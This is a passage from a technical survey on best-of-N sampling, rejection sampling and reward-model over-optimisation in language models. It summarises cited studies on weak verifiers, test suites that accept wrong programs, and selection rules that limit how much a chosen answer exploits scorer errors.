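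Best-of-N always draws exactly N samples, even if the first is clearly good or all of them are poor. Rejection sampling draws until an answer scores high enough to accept, which can take fewer or more than N samples. With the strict scorer from the table, rejection sampling can accept only answers rated as certain to be correct. This takes 5.6 samples on average and is always correct, while best-of-6 reaches 74% accuracy. With the lenient scorer, rejection sampling reaches 52% accuracy with an average of 1.7 samples, compared with 43% for best-of-2.

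Dorner and colleagues prove that when the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples. Any advantage disappears as the number of samples grows, because both methods approach the same accuracy limit, which is set by the verifier.

Rejection sampling also has practical drawbacks that the average doesn't reflect. Best-of-N can generate its N samples in parallel, while rejection sampling has to wait for each verdict before drawing the next sample. Its running time is unpredictable, and someone has to choose a threshold in advance without knowing p. On a question the model can't answer, a strict threshold could keep it sampling indefinitely.

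In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program gave about the same success as drawing a fixed number of samples and used 5–25% less of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised success by about 0.6 points.

### Experiments with Qwen and Llama models

Dorner and colleagues checked their formulas with small Qwen3 and Llama models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and MATH-500. One model wrote the answers, and another reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 10. In most experiments, they averaged five scores per answer.

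They first studied a few individual questions, with 1,000 answers to each. They used these answers to estimate each verifier's ROC curve, then used the curve to predict the accuracy of best-of-N and rejection sampling. The predictions closely matched simulated runs. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave nearly identical best-of-N accuracy up to three samples and then diverged, as the theory allows. On another, rejection sampling beat best-of-N throughout, even though one verifier's curve was not entirely concave.

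The simulated runs used the same 1,000 answers as the estimated curves. The match between the runs and the curves confirms that the formulas describe these methods correctly, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the results from a small sample.

The theorems apply to one question at a time, so the researchers also ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers. They capped rejection sampling at 25 attempts per question and counted the question as wrong if the verifier had accepted no answer by then. Rejection sampling was still more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, though best-of-N caught up at larger budgets. On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter verifier did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets but fell behind at larger ones, so a comparison using only a few samples would have missed the larger verifier's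 advantage.

### Weak models and thin tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is the best-known study of this ceiling and predates the ROC analysis. It tested the hope, held by some at the time, that cheap models could match expensive ones by writing programs until one passed the tests. The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. The tests that came with each task served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests was used to check whether accepted programs were correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

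One of the tasks asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The program passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the hidden ones.

Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when a weaker model had written them. If a strong model's accuracy with one sample is higher than the accuracy of a weak model's accepted programs, the weak model can't match the strong model by resampling. For example, a weak model whose accepted programs are correct 75% of the time can't match a model that is right 80% of the time with one sample. Several models in the study couldn't match GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy, even with unlimited samples.

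Stroebl and colleagues describe weaker models as having more false positives, but they measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas F is the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Iyengar calculated F from the same HumanEval data and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. For a weak model with p = 0.1 and F = 1.5%, 12% of accepted programs are wrong, compared with only 3% for a strong model with p = 0.9 and F = 31%. The strong model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger fraction of them.

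Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, less than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on those tasks. Iyengar found similarly uneven tests in programming contests, where F was zero for most problems and high for a few. An average ceiling can therefore cover many tasks where resampling is safe and some where it is not.

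### When a wrong answer has a cost

A wrong program that passes its tests can be worse than no program, because someone may rely on it. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, a wrong accepted program a negative value, and no accepted program a value of 0. When the negative value was −4, the best limit on the number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the scoring did not penalize additional attempts.

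It may seem odd that later attempts are riskier, since each sample is independent of the ones before. The reason is that rejections are evidence that the task is hard. The paper illustrates this with a model of two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B: 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the tests have rejected every earlier attempt, the chances for the next one are:

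| Attempt | Task is easy | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

The best number of attempts depends heavily on the model and on how much harm a wrong program does. As attempts increased, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, so many more attempts were worthwhile with Code Llama when errors did little harm. The researchers could not explain this difference. The finding that a few attempts are best therefore applies when errors are harmful and the tests check too little, and is not a general limit on resampling.

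### Stronger tests and newer models

Better tests raise the accuracy ceiling considerably. LiveCodeBench takes its tasks from programming contests, whose tests are designed to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 repaired programs that had passed those tests to the official judge of the contest site LeetCode, which rejected four (1.85%). The paper also cites a separate sample of 101 in which 6.5% were wrong. If resampled programs had similar error rates, the ceiling would be between 93% and 98%.

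Tests from ordinary software projects are weaker. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The new tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, the original tests had accepted 25 patches that failed to convert a password to text, because every password in those tests was already text. SWE-bench Pro, which is much harder for agents, had weak tests about as often, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have a better verifier.

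These agents did not keep resampling until a patch passed the benchmark's tests, so 19.8% does not directly measure the effect of resampling. Deliberate searching does find more gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an attacker looked for patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests. The attacker succeeded on 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

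Reported rates of false acceptance in software may be somewhat too high, because the stricter checks used to measure them can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected, but that on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues removed the tasks whose extended tests were plainly broken, but they may still have counted some correct programs as failures. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used language models to find wrong patches among those that had passed their tests. Two people each checked 15 of the flagged patches, and one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

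Newer models make mistakes that are harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* found that Qwen2.5-72B, used as a verifier, rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each verified difficult mathematics, and all three found errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest model.

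With reward models, part of this effect comes from the threshold. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of them. When he set the threshold separately for each model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often on only 9. The larger model's answers scored higher whether they were right or wrong. A uniform shift like this doesn't affect best-of-N, which only compares answers from the same model.

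A weak model can also close much of its gap with a stronger one if its errors are easy to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma 2 models on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which cut the 27-billion-parameter model's lead over the 9-billion-parameter one from 10.3 points to 2.5. Across whole subject areas, filtering usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weak and a strong model. The condition under which a weak model can never catch up depends on how accurate its accepted answers are, and these results show that the condition need not hold when the verifier is good.

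Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, leaving open what would happen with tests written by models, which coding agents now use to check their own patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examined such tests on 619 tasks and concluded that a reliable test suite must accept correct patches as well as reject wrong ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the known correct patch. Drawing more samples can compensate for a verifier that rejects some correct patches, but not if it rejects all of them.

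## When more samples make the chosen answer worse

False acceptances limit accuracy, but at a fixed rate they don't make a large pool worse than a small one. Best-of-N with a reward model can get worse as N grows, because it returns the highest-scoring answer, and that can increasingly be one the reward model overrates. In the water shut-off example, notice C won a pool of four because the reward model missed the contractor's name. A pool of a thousand would contain many notices with faults like that, and a usable notice would have to outscore all of them to be chosen.

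### The first careful measurements

Measuring this effect requires the true reward of a very large number of selected answers, and human judgements on that scale are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and defining its score as the true reward. They used the gold model to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They used best-of-N to select answers by proxy score and then checked the gold score of each selected answer.

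They also needed a measure of how hard the selection was pushing. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes the chosen answer. For best-of-N it follows from N alone. Give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score. Single answers from the base model fall evenly across the ranks, while the best of N has density N u^(N−1). Averaging log(N u^(N−1)) over that density gives

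KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This distance from the base model is 0 for one sample, 0.6 for four, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. It grows so slowly that the best of a thousand answers is still fairly typical of what the base model produces.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward, measured from the base model's average, closely followed the curve

gold reward = d(α − βd)

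α is the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that rate. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak came at 100 samples, the gold reward would return to the base model's level only at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data on up to 1,000 samples. They then tested its predictions by running best-of-N with up to 60,000 samples, and the results matched them well.

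Larger proxy reward models led to higher peaks in gold reward. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. When a larger model wrote the answers, selection improved them less because they were better to begin with, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

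The gold model is the main convenience of the design but also a weakness. It learned from human comparisons and shares its architecture with the proxies, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that both make. Measured by real human preferences, over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than it does in these curves.

Reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn higher scores, moved the model much further from the base model than best-of-N did for the same gain. But the two methods' results looked much alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence. The problem comes from optimizing an imperfect score, so it can also occur when a model revises its answers to raise a judge's score.

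### Why random error is not enough

Random errors in the scores make the winner disappointing without making it worse. Suppose true rewards and scoring errors are independent and both follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues show that an answer's expected true reward is then a fixed share of its score, with both measured from their averages:

expected true reward = score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

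If the two variances are equal, half of a high score is, on average, error. With standard deviations of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average score of 2.5 and an average true reward of 1.25. With 100 answers, those averages rise to 3.5 and 1.8. A perfect scorer choosing from the same 100 would get an average true reward of 2.5. More samples therefore widen the gap between score and true reward, but they still improve the chosen answer.

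True reward falls with more samples only if the reward model's errors become larger or more common among the highest-scoring answers. A reward model biased toward long, confident explanations makes such errors, because the answers that benefit most from the bias also score highest.

### How preference data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons behind each proxy but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share q of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no selection rule can gain more than

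σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2qM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a selection rule can do no better than pick the best of those 2qM.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence K from the base model is about log N − 1. More samples therefore stop helping, at the latest, when N reaches roughly the number of relevant comparisons, and a good reward model needs far more data to go further. When data are the limit, the gain grows as the square root of a logarithm, so doubling it means raising the number of relevant comparisons to its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

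The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The theorem limits the gain but does not predict that it will fall, and the researchers construct a proxy for which the guaranteed gain levels off. Whether accuracy drops after that depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes.

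### A contest between two top scores

Yano and colleagues trace the fall in accuracy on right-or-wrong tasks to how the scores of right and wrong answers compare. If each sample is right with probability p, about pN of the N samples are right and (1 − p)N are wrong. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

If the scores in a group follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly

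μ + σ √(2 log n)

The mean stays put as n grows, while the standard deviation is multiplied by an ever larger number. In small pools the group with the higher mean tends to win, and in very large pools the group with the wider spread does. That leaves four patterns:

| Scores of right answers, compared with wrong ones | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|
| Higher mean, wider spread | Rises towards 100% |
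| Lower mean, wider spread | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Higher mean, narrower spread | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Lower mean, narrower spread | Falls towards zero |

The argument holds for almost any continuous score distribution, not just bell curves. Going from one sample to two makes the chosen answer more likely to be right if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. With very many samples, the result depends only on whether right or wrong answers dominate the very highest scores.

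Over-optimisation is the third pattern. Setting the two top scores equal, and ignoring that the groups differ in size, gives the crossover:

n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

A modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can greatly change the crossover point, n*. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, and the standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. Then n* = e², or about 7 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 instead, n* = e^12.5, or about 270,000, which is more samples than anyone would normally draw.

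Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, not the exact best N. The difference can be large, as the accuracy of best-of-N in these two cases shows when p = 0.3:

| Samples | Standard deviations 1 and 1.5 | Standard deviations 1 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 43.6% | 53.9% |
| 64 | 30.3% | 60.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 58.8% |

Accuracy peaks at about six samples with the wider spread, which is close to n*. With the narrower spread, it peaks at about 61% near 130 samples, roughly 1/2,000 of n*. The two top scores are about level at the crossover, so accuracy there is near a half. If accuracy has climbed well above a half, it must start falling long before the crossover. With the narrower spread the fall is slow, and best-of-N is still right about 42% of the time at 270,000 samples.

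The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold is the density of right answers' scores divided by the density of wrong answers' scores. In the case with standard deviations 1 and 1.5, this ratio is 2.2 at a score of 1.8 but only 0.13 at a score of 5. The curve therefore starts almost flat, steepens, and flattens again, so it isn't concave and accuracy can fall as N grows. Because the slope at the origin is zero, the formula for the accuracy ceiling gives a limit of zero.

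Even when most of the highest-scoring answers are right, best-of-N with an imperfect reward model improves slowly as N grows. Yano and colleagues find that when scores follow a bell curve, the chance of failure falls roughly as a power of N, whereas with a perfect verifier it falls exponentially. If the scores of right answers have 1.2 times the standard deviation of the scores of wrong ones, the exponent is about −0.44, so ten times as many samples remove a little under two thirds of the failures, ignoring slowly changing factors.

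### How often real reward models behave this way

Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on answers that Brown and colleagues had collected, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They report score statistics for three sets of mathematics answers, and right answers always had the higher average score. For all but one reward model, wrong answers also had the larger variance on all three sets. For example, with Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter reward model on school mathematics, right answers had a mean score of 4.2 and a variance of 1.9, while wrong answers had a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 5.3. The crossover formula gives a few hundred samples for these figures, although they pool many questions.

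On 71% of problems, the scores of correct answers had a higher mean and a narrower spread than those of wrong answers. If scores followed bell curves exactly, accuracy on all of these problems would eventually fall to zero as the number of samples grew. Yet average accuracy kept rising throughout the range tested. With Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 33.5% at 32 samples to 39.5% at 8,192.

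The difference probably arises because the crossover can lie far beyond 8,192 samples and because real scores are often skewed. On one set of mathematics answers scored by a reward model called RAMO, a bell curve passed a test of fit for the right answers' scores 47% of the time, compared with 81% for a skewed curve.

Accuracy also falls sharply in some cases while the average rises. In the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same Skywork model was 15.7% at 32 samples, 16.2% at 256 and 4.9% at 8,192. A drop is expected because these cases were selected for over-optimisation, but its size matters to anyone who draws thousands of samples on a hard problem because average accuracy is still rising.

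The proposed remedy is to stop sampling early. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far and treats the curve with the higher mean as representing the right answers. If the other curve is wider and the estimated crossover has passed, sampling stops. With a planned budget of 8,192 samples, this reduced computation by 28% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. In the over-optimised cases it raised accuracy from 4.9% to 8.6%, still well below the accuracy with 32 samples. The rule is more convincing as a way to save computation than as a fix for over-optimisation. It can also stop too soon when wrong answers have the higher mean but right answers have the wider spread, though only 1.4% of cases had this pattern.

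### The best number of samples

The contest between top scores covers only answers that are either right or wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows any true reward between zero and a fixed maximum. The paper defines the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward, over answers from the base model. It compares best-of-N with a better source of answers, called the comparator. C measures how thinly the base model covers the comparator's answers. If the comparator draws only from the base model's right answers, C is 1/p, where p is the fraction of the base model's samples that are right, so C = 2 means that half are right.

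Without constants and logarithms, and with rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, best-of-N falls short of the comparator by at most about

C/N + √N × ε

The first term accounts for drawing too few samples, since a small pool may contain nothing as good as the comparator's answer. The second accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the average squared error among chosen answers is at most N × ε², and the average error is at most √N × ε.

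The sum is smallest when

N = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

For C = 2 and ε = 0.01, the best N is 400^(2/3), or about 54. For ε = 0.1, it is 40^(2/3), or about 12. A tenfold increase in error therefore cuts the best N by a factor of 4.6 and raises the bound's minimum by the same factor, from 0.11 to 0.51. These figures show the direction and rough size of the effect, but they are unsuitable as settings because the bound describes the worst case, and a real reward model may make most of its errors on answers that would never be chosen.

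Huang and colleagues also prove that the worst case can occur, with the shortfall growing like √N × ε for some combinations of base model, reward model and true reward. For any N, there are also cases where best-of-N falls short by about ε^(2/3), or 0.046 when ε = 0.01. No method can guarantee a shortfall below ε√C/4 in every case, but that limit is much lower than ε^(2/3) when the error is small. Even with a tuned N, best-of-N can thus be worse than the best possible method, because raising N finds better answers but also removes the protection against overrated ones.

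### A pessimistic selection rule

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that separates those jobs. It draws N answers and never accepts one that scores below a cut-off, λ. Above the cut-off, an answer's chance of acceptance is proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. The rule chooses λ so that the average excess over all N answers, counting those below λ as zero, equals a caution setting, β.

Suppose four answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.5, because the top two scores exceed it by 0.1 and 0.3, which averages 0.1 over all four answers. The rule is three times as likely to choose the answer scoring 0.8 as the one scoring 0.6, while best-of-4 would always choose the 0.8. With β = 0.2, the cut-off drops to 0.33, and the answer scoring 0.4 also has a small chance of being chosen.

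An extreme score gives an answer only a limited advantage, however many samples are drawn. With β set to ε/√C, the rule comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can achieve, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. However, ε and C are usually unknown, so β still has to be tuned.

In the experiments, Phi-3-Mini, a small model, generated 8,192 answers to each question from three benchmarks, and four reward models scored them. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic rule raised it by 12.4%. Most of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but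 used all 8,192 samples for best-of-N.

The small differences have a good explanation. On right-or-wrong tasks, the comparator that draws only right answers multiplies the base model's probability of each one by the same factor, 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of answering correctly. The first term of the bound then shrinks exponentially with N, so a moderate N is enough and tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal. The rule's theoretical advantage applies to graded rewards, which these benchmarks did not test.

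### Judging by wins instead of average reward

Block went on to question how far that conclusion matters in practice. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that tuned best-of-N is optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, once the measures of success and error change. Both papers assume independent samples and a reward model that is accurate on typical answers. They differ on these points:

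| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Share of comparisons won against a random answer from the base model, with ties counting half |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared gap between score and true reward | How often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two typical answers is better |
| Coverage by the base model | How many times likelier the comparator makes its answers, on average | How much of the comparator's probability lies above M times the base model's |

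Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or which answer wins, so pairwise error is the better measure for best-of-N. It also matches the comparisons developers use to train reward models.

The choice between average reward and win rate matters more. Suppose a rare answer is far more valuable than all the others, but the reward model doesn't score it highly. Missing that answer lowers average reward a lot but win rate only a little, because an excellent answer and a slightly better-than-average one can both beat the same opponent. Huang and colleagues use rare answers like this in the cases where they show best-of-N doing badly.

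The two results are therefore compatible. On right-or-wrong tasks, average reward and win rate differ only by a constant factor, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal. For answers graded on a scale, the conclusion depends on what the user wants. Win rate suits a chat product that competes for preference. It is a poor guide if one disastrous answer outweighs many small improvements, because a narrow loss and a disaster count equally.

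Changing the measure doesn't remove over-optimisation. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss caused by the reward model's errors grows in proportion to N times the pairwise error, up to a logarithmic factor, so N still needs tuning.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Sriraman and Block also give a much simpler rule that stops the decline. For a chosen number M, the rule draws N answers and returns a random one from the N/M with the highest scores. With M = 8 and 800 samples, it picks at random from the top 100.

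In the limit of many samples, this rule makes any answer at most M times as likely as it was under the base model. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 so much that it outscores all the others. Best-of-10,000 returns such an answer about 63% of the time. Choosing at random from the top eighth (M = 8) returns one about 0.08% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't change that.

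The rule works like a verifier with a threshold, except that the ranking sets the threshold. In the earlier case with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, about 43% of the answers in the top eighth are right, so the rule's accuracy stays near 43% however large N becomes. Best-of-N's accuracy fell from 44% with eight samples to 9.5% with a thousand.

This stability makes the extra samples much less useful. For a fixed M, Sriraman and Block's bound on the shortfall improves by only about 1/N as samples are added, and best-of-8 would have done about as well in this example with a small fraction of the compute. The rule is useful when a system draws a large pool anyway, or when nobody knows whether a large N is safe. M still needs tuning, and the researchers expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a decline isn't a concern. They prove their results but don't run experiments on language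 models.

They also show that the earlier pessimistic rule can do arbitrarily worse than this one by win rate, even with the best β, so neither rule is better for every purpose.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Both of these rules limit how much any high score counts, whether or not it is trustworthy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to identify which scores deserve less trust. A reward model should be most reliable on answers similar to its training data, so their method subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity from each score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

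A small second network measures how unfamiliar an answer is. It is trained on typical answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its predictions are less accurate for answers unlike its training data, so the size of its error is used as the penalty. A reinforcement learning technique uses the same kind of error for the opposite purpose, to reward an agent for exploring new situations. Training the network requires only prompts and the language model's own answers, with no labels for which answers are right.

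Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, and the same small reward model scored them in all three tests. The second network learned only from school mathematics (GSM8K), so the other two benchmarks tested it on unfamiliar questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at 512 samples:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
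| Reward score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On school mathematics, combining the reward score with the penalty worked best and removed most of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward score worked better. The penalty could reduce the effect of a bad reward model there, but using the score still made wrong answers more likely to be chosen.

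Accuracy depends on what the second network predicts and how large it is. When it predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representations, accuracy at 512 samples on school mathematics never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the best version in the same test. A larger network predicted the representations more accurately but usually led to worse answers, probably because it also learned to predict the representations of strange answers.

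Part of the gain may come from catching format errors rather than detecting overrated reasoning. In one example, the reward model scored a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format higher, while the penalty favored a short, correct one that followed it. A simple format check might also have caught the long solution.

The method also assumes that an unfamiliar answer is more likely to be bad than unusually good. That is reasonable for school mathematics, where correct solutions tend to look alike. But the method could penalize an original proof or piece of writing as much as a wrong answer that exploits the reward model. These benchmarks check only the final answer, so they can't show how often that would happen.

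## Which measures of reward model quality predict the gain

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark. Most benchmarks average over many kinds of answers, but best-of-N returns only the answer with the highest score, so a reward model can do well on a benchmark and still choose badly. Researchers measure reward model quality in at least four ways:

- Average squared error is the mean of (score − true reward)² over a set of answers.
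- Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt in which the better answer has the higher score.
- Best-of-N accuracy is the share of pools in which the highest-scoring answer is the best one.
- Top-score accuracy is the average true reward of the answers with the highest scores, such as the top 1%.

Squared error and pairwise error appear in the bounds on how far best-of-N can fall short, but those bounds describe worst cases and can't be used to predict which of two reward models will choose better answers.

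### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a language model writes ten answers whose true quality runs from 10 down to 1, and two reward models score them:

| True quality | Score from reward model X | Score from reward model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 |

Reward models X and Y each order 36 of the 45 possible pairs of ten answers correctly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 80%. But best-of-10 returns the best answer with X and the worst with Y. X's nine mistakes are between answers of similar quality, and none involves the best answer. Y's nine mistakes all involve the worst answer, which it scores above the other nine.

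The difference grows with the size of the pool. With a pool of two answers drawn at random from these ten, the chosen answer has an average quality of 7.0 with X and 6.3 with Y. With a pool of five, the averages are 8.3 and 5.2. Choosing an answer at random would give an average of 5.5.

X has the lower squared error here, 2.8 against 9.0 for Y, but rescaling the scores would change the errors without changing which answer scores highest. Top-score accuracy depends on how many answers count as the top. Y's three highest-scoring answers have an average quality of 6.7, which looks respectable, and the problem is visible only when the single highest-scoring answer is considered alone.

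Pairwise accuracy can also understate how well a reward model picks the best answer. In best-of-10, a reward model that always scored the best answer highest and ordered the other nine at random would have a pairwise accuracy of only 60%, but it would pick the best answer every time.

### Accuracy among the top-scored answers

Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at score rank u, which runs from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true reward of best-of-N as

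∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

Answers in the top 1% of scores carry about 4% of the weight in this average when N = 4 and 47% when N = 64. But a reward model fault that affects only those answers hardly changes pairwise accuracy.

Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-N curve can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises all the way to the top rank, drawing more samples never lowers the average true reward. When scoring errors are independent of true reward, the shape of Q depends on how common extreme errors are. Best-of-N keeps improving if the errors follow a bell curve, as in the earlier example, but levels off if extreme errors are somewhat more common. If they are much more common, best-of-N eventually does no better than picking at random. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. In one simulation where more samples lowered the true reward, the scores still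 ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

The researchers also produced such a fault deliberately. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, and a reward model called Tulu scored them. When Tulu was given both the question and the answer, accuracy peaked at 64 samples and did not fall significantly afterwards. With only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 samples and had fallen by 6 points at 256. Removing the question also took answers in the top 1% of scores from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate. Replacing the missing question with a placeholder eliminated most of the decline, so the unfamiliar format seems to have done more harm than the missing information.

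Faults like this were uncommon on public data. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, the few clear declines all occurred in code generation. Gui and colleagues used half the data to predict where a cap on N would help and the other half to check the predictions. Accuracy among the top four answers predicted where a cap would help about as well as pairwise accuracy did. Pairwise accuracy therefore seems a reasonable guide for pools of a few dozen answers, and measuring the top scores mainly helps identify which values of N are risky.

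### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which reward models choose among several answers. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

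To test how well answers follow precise instructions, the researchers gave prompts a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter u. Only one of the four answers obeys it. All four come from the same language model so that they differ little in other respects.

The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% overall and scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Claude Opus 4, used as a judge, and two 70-billion-parameter reward models each scored 41.9% on precise instructions. The contractor's name in the water shut-off notice broke a precise instruction, and a simple script would have caught it.

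To test whether RewardBench 2 predicts gains from best-of-N, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average accuracy of its choices was 0.87. The correlation was lower for IFEval, which tests instruction following.

They also used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. Six of them show how differently the two uses can turn out:

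| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama, two sets of preference data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, two sets of preference data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
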